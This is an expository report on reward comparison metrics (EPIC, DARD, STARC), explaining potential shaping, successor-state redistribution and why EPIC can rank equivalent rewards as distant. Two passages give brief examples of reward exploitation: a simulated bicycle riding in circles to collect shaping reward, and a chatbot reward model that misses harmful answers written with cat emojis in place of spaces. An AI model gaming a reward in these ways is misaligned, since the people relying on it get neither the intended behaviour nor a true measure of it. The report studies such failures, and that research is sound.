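# Reward comparison metrics and successor-state redistribution: EPIC, DARD and STARC

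## Why measure the distance between two reward functions?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets the reward for each event and so determines what the agent ends up doing. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game in one line, but writing one is hard for most other tasks. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) write in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even fitting a peg into a hole usually requires a learned reward function if only camera images are available. Reward learning methods infer such a function from data, mostly from an expert's demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

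A learned reward function is an estimate of another reward function, and anyone who plans to optimize it will want to know how much the two differ. Reward comparison metrics measure that difference. The main proposals are EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, 2020), DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, 2022) and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison, 2023). All three are designed to ignore certain differences between reward functions, but not the same ones. The reason for ignoring any differences lies in how reward determines behaviour.

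### Reward, value and regret

The usual model is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ). S is a set of states and A a set of actions. For each state s and action a, the transition function τ gives a probability distribution over the next state s', regardless of anything earlier. The first state is drawn from the initial distribution μ₀. R is the reward function, here always a transition reward R(s,a,s'), which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Many treatments let reward depend only on s, or on s and a. Including s' lets R give the same state and action different rewards for different next states, which will be important later in this report.

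The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows π passes through a trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the return of that trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

G(ξ) = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

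Since starts, actions and transitions may all be random, a policy has no single return, only an average one. This is the policy value:

J(π) = E[G(ξ)]

The value function Vπ(s) is the same average for trajectories that start in s, so J(π) is the mean of Vπ(s₀) over the initial distribution. A policy with the highest J is optimal. J also ranks all policies, and this ranking is called the policy order. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but rank the other policies differently.

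Now let R₁ be the true reward function and R₂ a learned one, with values J₁ and J₂. Suppose J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), so that someone who trusts R₂ would gladly replace π₁ by π₂. The true cost of the replacement is the regret:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)

In words, it is the value lost under the true reward by following the policy that ranks higher under the other one. The figure depends on the units of R₁, and so Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, compare it with the whole range of values available, max J₁ − min J₁. If π₁ is the best policy under R₁, the normalized regret is

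(max J₁ − J₁(π₂)) / (max J₁ − min J₁),

which is 0 when π₂ is also optimal and 1 when π₂ is the worst policy there is. A useful distance between R₁ and R₂ ought to have something to do with this quantity.

### Where the obvious tests fail

The simplest measure treats each reward function as a list of numbers, one per transition, and takes the Euclidean (L2) distance between the lists. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues reject it in a footnote. Multiplying R by a constant c > 1 scales every policy's value by c and leaves the policy order unchanged, yet the distance between R and cR is (c − 1)‖R‖, which can be made arbitrarily large. For a small ε > 0, εR and −εR are only 2ε‖R‖ apart, but they rank policies in opposite orders (unless all policies tie). The L2 distance therefore doesn't show whether two reward functions rank policies similarly.

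The standard way to check a machine learning model is to measure its error on held-out data. But a policy optimized for a learned reward may visit transitions that were rare in the test set, and the test error gives almost no information about the reward model's accuracy on those. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has low error on the data distribution but still yields a policy with large regret.

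Their analysis uses the simpler rewards that depend on s and a only. It fixes a data distribution D over state-action pairs and measures the expected error of the learned reward under D, as a fraction of the true reward's range. There is a positive result: if D gives every pair some probability, then a small enough error ε does guarantee that regret stays below any chosen limit L. How small is small enough? Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the sufficient condition

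ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min D(s,a) · L,

and the bound is tight up to a factor of √2. The damaging term is min D(s,a), the probability of the rarest pair. With a million state-action pairs the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, and because the range of J is at most the range of R divided by 1 − γ, the condition then demands an error below about 0.7 millionths of L. No realistic test set could certify that.

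The corresponding negative result has a short proof. If a bad policy's state-action pairs together have probability less than ε under D, a reward model can equal the true reward everywhere else and be very high on those pairs. Its expected error is tiny, but the bad policy is optimal for it. Fluri's example is a chatbot whose reward model penalizes harmful answers in ordinary prose, but whose training data contain almost no examples of the same answers with a cat emoji in place of each space. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair, the construction works for every data distribution, because D cannot give all of them a probability above ε. These worst-case results show that such a reward model exists but, as Fluri notes, not how often training would produce one.

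The remaining option is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method and describe as the usual practice. It takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may mean that the reward is wrong or only that training failed. A good result can also mislead, because the method tests only the policy that the learned reward ranks highest, in one environment. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and the rollouts look perfect. If A is unreachable in deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

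### Changes that leave the policy order alone

Comparing reward functions directly avoids the training step, but the comparison must account for different reward functions that rank policies identically. The simplest case is positive scaling, which replaces R with cR for some c > 0. This multiplies every policy's expected return J by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and set

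R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back down. The idea comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to help an agent learn faster. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

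A carelessly chosen bonus can change which behaviour is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that receives −1 for each step and 100 at the goal, without discounting. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip then gives 1, so going back and forth forever yields more reward than reaching the goal. Something like this happened in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle, which they rewarded for driving towards the goal but did not punish for driving away, rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the bicycle gains 3 for going forward and loses 3 for going back,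 so a round trip gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

The general argument is a telescoping sum. Over the first n steps of a trajectory, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If Φ is bounded and γ < 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's policy has no influence on the first state. Taking the average over starts,

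J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] for every policy π.

Every policy's expected return falls by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same, optimal policies stay optimal, and near-optimal ones stay exactly as close to optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the path.

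Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to k/(γ − 1) in all states, so constant shifts need no separate treatment. If an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the return, and a policy could affect it by choosing where to stop. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, remove this term by requiring Φ to be zero in terminal states.

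Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential shaping term preserves the set of optimal policies under any transition function. They also proved the converse, that if F is any other function of transitions, then for some reward R and some transition function, R + F has different optimal policies from R. Gleave and colleagues state this converse more strongly, saying that for some reward and transition function, R + F and R have no optimal policy in common.

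A reward that is zero everywhere shows why the converse should hold. Every policy is optimal under this reward, and adding F keeps them all optimal only if every policy collects the same total of F from a given start. If that must be true under all possible dynamics, the total can depend only on the starting state. If W(s) is that total, then looking one step ahead gives W(s) = F(s,a,s') + γW(s'), so F(s,a,s') = W(s) − γW(s'), which is potential shaping with Φ = −W.

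The converse depends heavily on the condition "under all possible dynamics". The 1999 proof assumes that the transition function could be anything, so an agent might jump from any state to any other. Usually we know more than that. In a grid, for example, we may not know where the walls are, but we know that the agent can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds with a fair amount of such knowledge. It holds if, whenever two different next states can follow a state, the permitted transitions include one action leading to the first and a different action leading to the second. If the dynamics are known completely, though, successor-state redistribution is harmless as well as shaping. It shifts reward among the next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

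### From equivalence to a distance

For this purpose, the distance between R and any scaled or shaped copy of R must be zero. This rules out a metric, which is zero only between identical objects, but not a pseudometric, which can also be zero between different ones. A pseudometric is a function d that is never negative, has d(x,x) = 0, is symmetric (d(x,y) = d(y,x)), and satisfies the triangle inequality (d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z)).

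The true reward function is usually available for comparison only in benchmarks, and even there it may take a lot of work to query. Gleave and colleagues suggest doing that work once, to fit a proxy reward within distance ε of the true reward. By the triangle inequality, any learned reward at distance x from the proxy is then at most x + ε from the true reward. When there is no true reward to query, they propose grouping reward models trained by different methods and trusting the larger groups more, because several methods have produced similar rewards. This seems reasonable unless the methods share the same mistake, which could easily happen if the models are trained on the same human data.

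Constructing such a pseudometric takes three steps.

1. Canonicalize. Map each reward function R to a representative c(R), chosen so that equivalent reward functions (R and all its shaped versions, for instance) have the same representative.
2. Normalize. Divide c(R) by its size n(c(R)), where n is a norm, so that R and 5R end up at the same point. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure. Take an ordinary distance m between the two results.

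As a formula,

d(R₁,R₂) = m( c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)) ).

This fixes both failures of the raw distance. Suppose c is linear and n and m both use the L2 norm. Then R and λR are at distance 0 for any positive constant λ. The rewards εR and −εR map to opposite points of the unit sphere, so they are at distance 2, the maximum, however small ε is.

The first step leaves the most room for choice. Jenner and colleagues show that with finitely many states and actions, and a positive weight on each permitted transition, every family of rewards related by shaping has exactly one member of smallest weighted L2 norm, and that member can serve as c(R). Other rules pick other representatives. A rule can also treat a wider family of changes as equivalent, but this requires some knowledge of the dynamics. The last step also involves a choice, because m has to give each transition some weight. The weights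 often come from a coverage distribution, which is the distribution of transitions over which the two rewards are compared. A large disagreement on a transition with almost no weight can go unnoticed, as can one on a transition that is rare in a test set.

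## What is successor-state redistribution, and how common is it among equivalent rewards?

A change in how someone is paid can be a successor-state redistribution. Suppose a courier earns 10 for every parcel she sends, and her firm considers paying her 12.5 for every parcel that arrives instead. If four in five parcels arrive, she earns an average of 10 per parcel sent under both schemes, so she has no reason to work differently if she cares only about her average pay.

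Skalse and colleagues introduced this class of changes in their 2022 paper on invariance, under the name S'-redistribution. A reward R₂ is a successor-state redistribution of R₁ under the transition function τ if

E[R₂(s,a,S')] = E[R₁(s,a,S')] for every state s and action a,

where S' is the random next state, with distribution τ(s,a). The condition restricts only the average over next states. The reward for any single next state can be as high or low as we like, provided that the rewards for the others make up for it.

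The proof that this changes no policy's value takes two lines. Write R̄(s,a) for the expected reward E[R(s,a,S')]. Then, for any policy π,

J(π) = E[R(S₀,A₀,S₁)] + γE[R(S₁,A₁,S₂)] + γ²E[R(S₂,A₂,S₃)] + …

= E[R̄(S₀,A₀)] + γE[R̄(S₁,A₁)] + γ²E[R̄(S₂,A₂)] + …

The second line follows because the next state depends only on the current state and action. R₁ and R₂ have the same R̄, so J₁(π) = J₂(π). Redistribution therefore leaves policy values unchanged, unlike shaping, which adds the same constant to all of them.

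Redistribution also leaves the Q-function unchanged, while shaping lowers Q_π(s,a) by Φ(s). Q_π(s,a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π, so Q_π(s,a) = R̄(s,a) + γE[V_π(S')]. Skalse and colleagues solve this equation for R̄ to prove the converse: if two rewards give even one policy the same Q-function, they have the same R̄ and can differ only by redistribution.

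### Possible and impossible next states

The definition covers two kinds of change. The first, possible-successor redistribution, moves reward among next states that can occur. It needs random transitions, because if an action has only one possible next state, there is no other possible state to move the reward to. The courier's two pay schemes are an example.

An impossible-transition change alters rewards only on transitions of probability zero. These have no weight in the expectation, so any change to them satisfies the definition. In a grid where an agent moves one square at a time, we can set the reward for jumping between opposite corners to a million without changing any policy's value. A reward function on S × A × S still assigns a number to every combination of state, action and next state, so a neural network trained only on real transitions will output some number for the jump.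 A distance that includes the jump will depend on that number, even though it has no effect on behaviour.

Every redistribution splits into a change to the rewards of impossible transitions and a change to the rewards of possible ones. Only the first can be nonzero when transitions are deterministic, and only the second when every state can follow every action.

Unlike shaping, both kinds depend on the transition function, because the definition takes an expectation over particular transition probabilities. If only three in five parcels arrive, payment on arrival averages 7.5 per parcel sent, while payment on sending is still 10, so the two schemes are no longer equivalent.

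Shaping lowers all returns from a given start equally, so it cannot change which of two trajectories from that start has the higher return. Possible-successor redistribution can change this ranking. For example, a courier whose parcel gets lost earns 10 under one scheme and nothing under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the returns of all trajectories that can occur from the starting states determine the reward, except for shaping with Φ = 0 at every start and changes on transitions that the agent can never reach. Someone who knows these returns can therefore detect possible-successor redistribution, even though the policy values are the same.

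### Two states and three rewards

A very small decision process is enough to show all this in numbers. It has two states, x and y, and two actions, a and b. Every move leads to x or y with probability 1/2, whatever the current state and action. The agent also starts in x or y with probability 1/2, and γ = 0.5. Action b earns 0 under all three of the rewards below. Action a earns the following, from either state:

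| Reward | a, reaching x | a, reaching y | Expected reward of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R₂ | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| R₃ | 1 | −3 | −1 |

R₁ and R₂ have the same expected reward for each state and action, so they differ by successor-state redistribution. Since all eight transitions can occur, this redistribution is of the possible-successor kind. R₃ is a redistribution of −R₁, but not of R₁.

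Let p be the probability that a policy takes a in state x, and q the probability that it takes a in state y. At each step the agent is equally likely to be in either state, so it takes a with probability (p + q)/2. The discount weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 2. Hence

J₁ = p + q, J₂ = p + q, J₃ = −(p + q).

Under R₁ and R₂, the best policy always takes a and has value 2, and the worst always takes b and has value 0. R₃ reverses the whole order of policies. Someone who optimized R₃ when R₁ was the true reward would always take b, with a normalized regret of 1.

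Scaling and shaping cannot turn R₁ into R₂. Action b earns 0 under both rewards and scaling doesn't change a zero, so the shaping term would have to be 0 on every transition b produces. For a move from x back to x, the term is γΦ(x) − Φ(x) = −0.5Φ(x), which is 0 only if Φ(x) = 0, and the same holds for y. That rules out shaping, and scaling alone fails because R₁ gives equal rewards for reaching x and y after a, while R₂ doesn't.

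The raw L2 distance does not distinguish here between a reward with the same policy order as R₂ and one with the opposite order. Written as lists of eight numbers, R₁ and R₃ are both at distance 4 from R₂.

The returns of single trajectories differ between R₁ and R₂. An agent that always takes action a gets a return of exactly 2 under R₁. Under R₂ it gets 6 if it reaches x every time and −2 if it reaches y every time. The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is about 2.3. This spread doesn't matter to an agent that maximizes expected return, but it does matter to a risk-averse agent, for which R₁ and R₂ would not be equivalent.

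### Which changes preserve the policy order?

For a fixed transition function, starting distribution and discount factor, two rewards have the same policy order if and only if potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and positive scaling, in any order, turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues had left to future work the question of whether any other changes preserve the policy order.

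The "if" half is already clear. The "only if" half relies on the occupancy measure of a policy,

d_π(s,a) = P(S₀=s, A₀=a) + γP(S₁=s, A₁=a) + γ²P(S₂=s, A₂=a) + …,

which is the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Multiplying each entry by the expected reward and adding up gives the policy value:

J(π) = Σ d_π(s,a) · R̄(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

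The expected return therefore depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, and on the reward only through R̄, a list of |S||A| numbers (|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions). Two rewards have the same list exactly when they differ by redistribution, so the rest of the proof can work with these lists.

In the two-state example, each state receives a total weight of 1, so the occupancy measures are d(x,a) = p, d(x,b) = 1 − p, d(y,a) = q and d(y,b) = 1 − q. These four entries add up to 2 for every policy. In general, the entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ).

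The set of occupancy measures has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. A policy has that many free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. If it takes every action with positive probability, we can recover it from its occupancy measure by dividing d(s,a) by the total for state s, so no two such policies have the same measure. Skalse and Abate also show that all the measures lie in a flat space of at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. This is because shaping with a potential that averages zero over the starting states changes R̄ but leaves every J(π) unchanged, which would be impossible if the measures spanned all |S||A| dimensions. Invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, then implies that the measures of these policies form an open region in that space, so any small enough move within the space leads to the measure of another such policy. In the two-state example, this region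 is the inside of the square of points (p, q).

J₁ and J₂ are both linear on this region. If two linear functions rank all the points of an open region the same way, they have the same level sets and increase in the same direction. So J₁ = cJ₂ + k for some constants c > 0 and k.

To go from values back to rewards, we scale R₂ by c and shape it with a constant potential that adds k to every policy value. The new reward has the same policy values as R₁. By linear algebra, the lists R̄ that give these values form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. Shaping with potentials that average zero over the starting states also produces |S| − 1 dimensions of such lists, so the two spaces are the same. One more shaping step therefore makes the two rewards' lists equal, and any remaining difference between the rewards is redistribution.

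### Keeping only the optimal policies

A weaker requirement is that two rewards should have the same optimal policies, even if they rank the other policies differently. This allows more changes. Skalse and colleagues describe them with a function Ψ of states. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if some Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ is then the optimal value function of R₂. We may choose any such function and lower the rewards of suboptimal actions as far as we like.

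For instance, suppose the reward for taking a in y under R₁ in the two-state example is raised from 1 to 3. The condition holds with Ψ(x) = 3 and Ψ(y) = 5, and always taking a is still the only optimal policy. But J is now p + 3q. A policy that takes a only in x has value 1 under both rewards. A policy that never takes a in x and takes it half the time in y rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so it now ranks above the first.

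Requiring two rewards to have the same policy order is much stricter than requiring them to have the same optimal policies. In this example, the optimal policies depend only on whether a is better than b, worse or equally good in each state, which makes nine cases. The policy order also depends on the ratio between the advantage of a in x and its advantage in y, which can take infinitely many values. More generally, Skalse and Abate find that grouping rewards by their optimal policies gives a finite number of classes, (2^|A| − 1)^|S|, while there are uncountably many policy orders.

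The weaker requirement is enough if we can always find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often can't guarantee this, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies. An algorithm that finds only the second-best policy under a learned reward may do very badly if that policy ranks near the bottom under the true reward.

### Counting dimensions

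The policy-order theorem makes it possible to measure how much of the freedom among equivalent rewards comes from redistribution. A transition reward consists of |S|²|A| numbers. For each of the |S||A| state-action pairs, redistribution can change |S| numbers as long as their average stays the same, which gives |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions. Shaping has one free number per state, which gives |S| dimensions.

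We can add these two figures only if shaping and redistribution don't overlap. A shaping term that was also a redistribution would have expected value zero everywhere, which means that Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S')] for every state and action. Take the state where |Φ| is largest. The right-hand side is at most γ times that largest value, and since γ < 1, the largest value must be zero. So Φ is zero everywhere and the two have nothing in common except no change at all. What remains is

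|S|²|A| − |S||A|(|S| − 1) − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1),

the same as the number of free numbers in a policy. In the two-state example, 4 of the 8 dimensions belong to redistribution and 2 to shaping. The remaining 2 are the expected advantage of a over b in x and in y. These are (1, 1) for both R₁ and R₂, and (−1, −1) for R₃.

With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 4,096 dimensions. Redistribution accounts for 3,968 of them and shaping for 32, which leaves 96 to determine the policy order. Because scaling doesn't affect the order, only the direction of this 96-dimensional remainder matters. Redistribution makes up 99.2 per cent of the 4,000 dimensions in which the reward can change without reordering policies, and 31/32, or about 97 per cent, of all 4,096. In general, its share of all dimensions is 1 − 1/|S|, which doesn't depend on the number of actions and approaches one as the number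 of states grows.

How these 3,968 dimensions divide between the two kinds of redistribution depends on how random the environment is. If every action has k possible next states, there are 128(k − 1) dimensions of possible-successor redistribution and 128(32 − k) of impossible-transition changes:

| Possible next states per action | Possible-successor redistribution | Impossible-transition changes | Shaping | Remaining |
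|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,968 | 32 | 96 |
| 4 | 384 | 3,584 | 32 | 96 |
| 32 | 3,968 | 0 | 32 | 96 |

In most environments an action can lead to only a few states, so most of the freedom to redistribute reward involves transitions that never happen. If we ignore those transitions and each action has four possible next states, the reward has 512 relevant values, and redistribution still accounts for 384 of the degrees of freedom, or 75 per cent. It disappears only when every action has just one possible next state.

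A count of dimensions gives the number of independent ways to alter a reward without consequences. It doesn't measure how often learned rewards differ in those ways, or by how much, because that depends on the data and on the form of the reward model.

A modeller can also remove the freedom by letting rewards depend only on s and a. The reward is then the same for all next states, so no nontrivial redistribution is possible. This reduces the 4,096 numbers to 128, of which 96 still determine the policy order. Researchers have often overlooked redistribution because of this restriction. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that two earlier analyses of which rewards fit an observed policy let reward depend on the state alone or on the state and action. Those analyses therefore missed structure that appears when reward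 may also depend on the next state.

Even then, redistribution has a part to play. Shaping usually makes the reward depend on the next state, so by itself it would often break the restriction. But shaping followed by redistribution can produce

R(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s),

where the expected potential of the next state has replaced its actual potential. Skalse and Abate point out that this combination stays within the restricted class for every Φ, although, in general, shaping alone does so only when Φ is constant. It accounts for the other 32 of the 128 dimensions. Unlike ordinary shaping, it requires knowledge of the transition probabilities.

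## How does EPIC cancel potential shaping, and why does redistribution survive?

EPIC canonicalizes and normalizes rewards, then measures the distance between them, without using the transition function. Its canonicalization maps all shaped versions of a reward to the same representative, and a correlation then does the normalizing and measuring. Neither the canonicalization nor the correlation removes redistribution, so EPIC can assign a large distance to two rewards that order policies the same way.

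### The canonical reward

The canonicalization needs a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions. Draw two states S and S' independently from D_S, and an action A from D_A. Gleave and colleagues then define

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

The formula is easier to read with an abbreviation. Let M(s) = E[R(s,A,S')], the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both random. Then

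C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γE[M(S)].

The two middle terms are potential shaping, with M as the potential. The last term is a constant shift, which is also a form of shaping. So C(R) is a shaped version of R.

Now replace R by a shaped reward R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and let m be the average of Φ under D_S. Each of the four terms changes as follows:

| Term of C | What shaping adds to it |
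|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s',A,S')] | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s,A,S')] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −E[γR(S,A,S')] | γm − γ²m |

The right-hand column sums to zero, so C(R') = C(R). The second row removes the potential of the next state, the third removes the potential of the current state, and the fourth cancels the averages left by the other two. The fourth row requires S and S' to have the same distribution, because otherwise Φ would have two different averages. Even then, only a constant would remain, which wouldn't affect the next step of EPIC. For the same reason, Gleave and colleagues omit the fourth term when they compute the distance from samples.

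The converse also holds, so C removes only shaping. If C(R₁) = C(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are both shaped versions of the same reward, and therefore of each other.

### Correlation over a coverage distribution

The remaining steps compare C(R₁) and C(R₂) over a coverage distribution D. Draw a random transition from D, and let X and Y be the two canonical rewards of that transition. To standardize a random variable, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. The Pearson correlation ρ(X,Y) is the average product of X and Y after standardizing both, and the Pearson distance is

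√((1 − ρ)/2).

The Pearson distance between two variables is 0 when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant (ρ = 1), about 0.707 when they are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 1 when one is a negative multiple of the other plus a constant (ρ = −1). The EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is the Pearson distance between C(R₁) and C(R₂).

Standardizing a variable removes its scale and shift. If we replace X with 5X + 2, the mean m becomes 5m + 2 and the standard deviation is multiplied by 5, so the standardized variable stays the same. Because C is linear, multiplying R by 5 multiplies C(R) by 5, which leaves the distance unchanged. Together with the cancellation above, this means that any two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have distance zero.

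The square root makes the result a pseudometric. Standardized variables have mean square 1, so the mean square of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, which is four times the squared Pearson distance. The Pearson distance is therefore half the L2 distance between the standardized variables and inherits the triangle inequality. If D draws s, a and s' independently from D_S, D_A and D_S, then C(R) already has mean zero, and standardizing it just divides it by a weighted L2 norm. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC then fits the general formula exactly, with L2 norms for both n and m and a factor of one half. Gleave and colleagues allow different distributions for the two steps, but Skalse and colleagues add that this breaks some of the theoretical results.

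D determines which transitions count in the correlation, while D_S and D_A supply the averages M that cancel the potentials. The cancellation works for any D_S and D_A, but the distance still depends on them. If a state never appears in D or D_S, rewards in that state don't affect the distance. Gleave and colleagues recommend a D that covers a broad range of plausible transitions. In most of their experiments, they collect transitions by running a policy, use these as D, and set D_S and D_A to the frequencies of the states and actions in D.

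### Where redistribution gets through

Let Z be the difference between a reward and a redistribution of it, so that E[Z(s,a,S')] = 0 for every state and action under the true dynamics. Since C is linear, the canonical forms differ by C(Z), which is

Z(s,a,s') + γM_Z(s') − M_Z(s) − γE[M_Z(S)],

where M_Z is the average M computed for Z. Everything after the first term is a function of s' alone, a function of s alone or a constant. That is enough to cancel a shaping term, which has the same form. It can't cancel a Z that moves reward among the next states of one action and leaves other actions alone. In fact C(Z) is zero only if Z is potential shaping, and no redistribution is potential shaping except the one that changes nothing. EPIC's canonicalization therefore never removes a redistribution completely.

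Possible-successor redistribution enters mainly through the first term, R(s,a,s'), which has a separate reward for each next state. To remove it, C would have to average this term over the next states of each action, weighted by their true probabilities.

Impossible-transition changes have another way in. One might hope to exclude them by choosing a coverage distribution D that contains only real transitions. But the averages M draw the next state from D_S regardless of where the agent is and what it does, so they include jumps that the agent could never make. Gleave and colleagues work out how much one transition matters. If the reward for going from u to v by action a changes by λ, the shaping that C applies changes by at most

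λ(1 + γD_S(u)) · D_A(a) · D_S(v),

and the moves out of u to other states change by exactly this amount. Take a grid with 32 states and 4 actions, with uniform D_S and D_A and γ = 0.95. If a reward model assigns a million to one impossible jump between opposite corners, the canonical reward of every move from the first corner to another square falls by about 8,000. This includes the real moves. If the ordinary rewards are around 1, the distance between this model and one that assigns 0 to the jump will mostly reflect an event that never happens.

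Gleave and colleagues derived the bound to argue for a broad D_S and D_A, which limit the influence of any single transition. This helps when one value is bad, but a learned model may give unreliable values for many impossible transitions at once.

### EPIC in the two-state example

The redistribution in the two-state example is entirely among possible successors. Let D_S and D_A be uniform, and let D give each of the eight transitions weight 1/8. An agent choosing actions at random would produce the same frequencies, so D is as realistic as it could be.

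The average M(s) is the same in both states for each reward. It is 0.5 for R₁ and R₂ and −0.5 for R₃. With γ = 0.5, the canonical form of R₁ is R₁ + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25, or R₁ − 0.5. In the same way, C(R₂) = R₂ − 0.5 and C(R₃) = R₃ + 0.5:

| | a, reaching x | a, reaching y | b, reaching x or y | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight under D | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | |
| C(R₁) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
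| C(R₂) | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C(R₃) | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All three have mean zero, so each correlation is the average product divided by the two standard deviations. For R₁ and R₂, which have the same policy order,

ρ = (1.25/4 − 0.75/4 + 0.25/2) / (0.5 × 1.5) = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3,

which gives an EPIC distance of √(1/3), or about 0.577. For R₂ and R₃, which have opposite policy orders,

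ρ = (3.75/4 + 3.75/4 − 0.25/2) / (1.5 × 1.5) = 1.75/2.25 = 7/9,

which gives an EPIC distance of √(1/9) = 1/3. The opposed rewards are closer together than the equivalent ones. Someone who chose between R₁ and R₃ as a stand-in for R₂ by picking the smaller distance would choose R₃, and would end up with the worst policy there is.

This happens because only 0.25 of C(R₂)'s variance of 2.25 comes from the difference in expected reward between a and b, which is all that matters for the policy order in this environment. The other 2 comes from the gap of 4 in reward between reaching x and reaching y after action a. R₃ has the same gap, which adds 2 to the covariance of R₂ and R₃, while their opposite rankings of a and b subtract only 0.25. R₁ has no such gap, so its covariance with R₂ is just 0.25.

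The EPIC distance can be arbitrarily close to 0 for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, and arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1 for equivalent rewards. Suppose we add k to the reward for reaching x after a and subtract k for reaching y. Applying this change to R₁ with k = 2 gives R₂, and applying it to −R₁ gives R₃. For general k, the EPIC distance between the two resulting rewards is 1/√(1 + 2k²), which is 1/3 at k = 2 and about 0.07 at k = 10, although the two rewards always rank policies in opposite orders. If we instead apply the change to R₁ once with k and once with −k, the resulting rewards are equivalent, but the distance between them is √(2k²/(1 + 2k²)), about 0.94 at k = 2 and 0.998 at k = 10.

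The second failure can be constructed from any reward R in any environment with at least two states. Let Z be any nonzero reward whose expectation over next states is zero for every state and action. Then R + kZ and R − kZ are redistributions of each other for every k. As k grows, their canonical forms are dominated by kC(Z) and −kC(Z), so their correlation tends to −1 and their distance to 1, provided that D gives every transition some weight.

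Comparing the returns of whole episodes doesn't solve the problem either. Gleave and colleagues use this comparison as a baseline called Episode Return Correlation (ERC), the Pearson distance between the two reward functions' returns on randomly drawn episodes. In the two-state example with random actions, each step is an independent draw from the same eight transitions, so the returns have the same correlation as single rewards, and the ERC distances are again 0.577 and 1/3.

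### Why leave out the dynamics?

Gleave and colleagues left out the dynamics on purpose because they wanted two rewards to be at distance zero only if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the given states, actions and discount factor. Ng and colleagues showed that shaping is the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies in all these environments. The agent's designers typically don't know the transition function or the starting distribution exactly, and either may change between training and deployment. A transition that is impossible in training may be possible later, so Gleave and colleagues count it as an advantage that C also evaluates rewards on such transitions.

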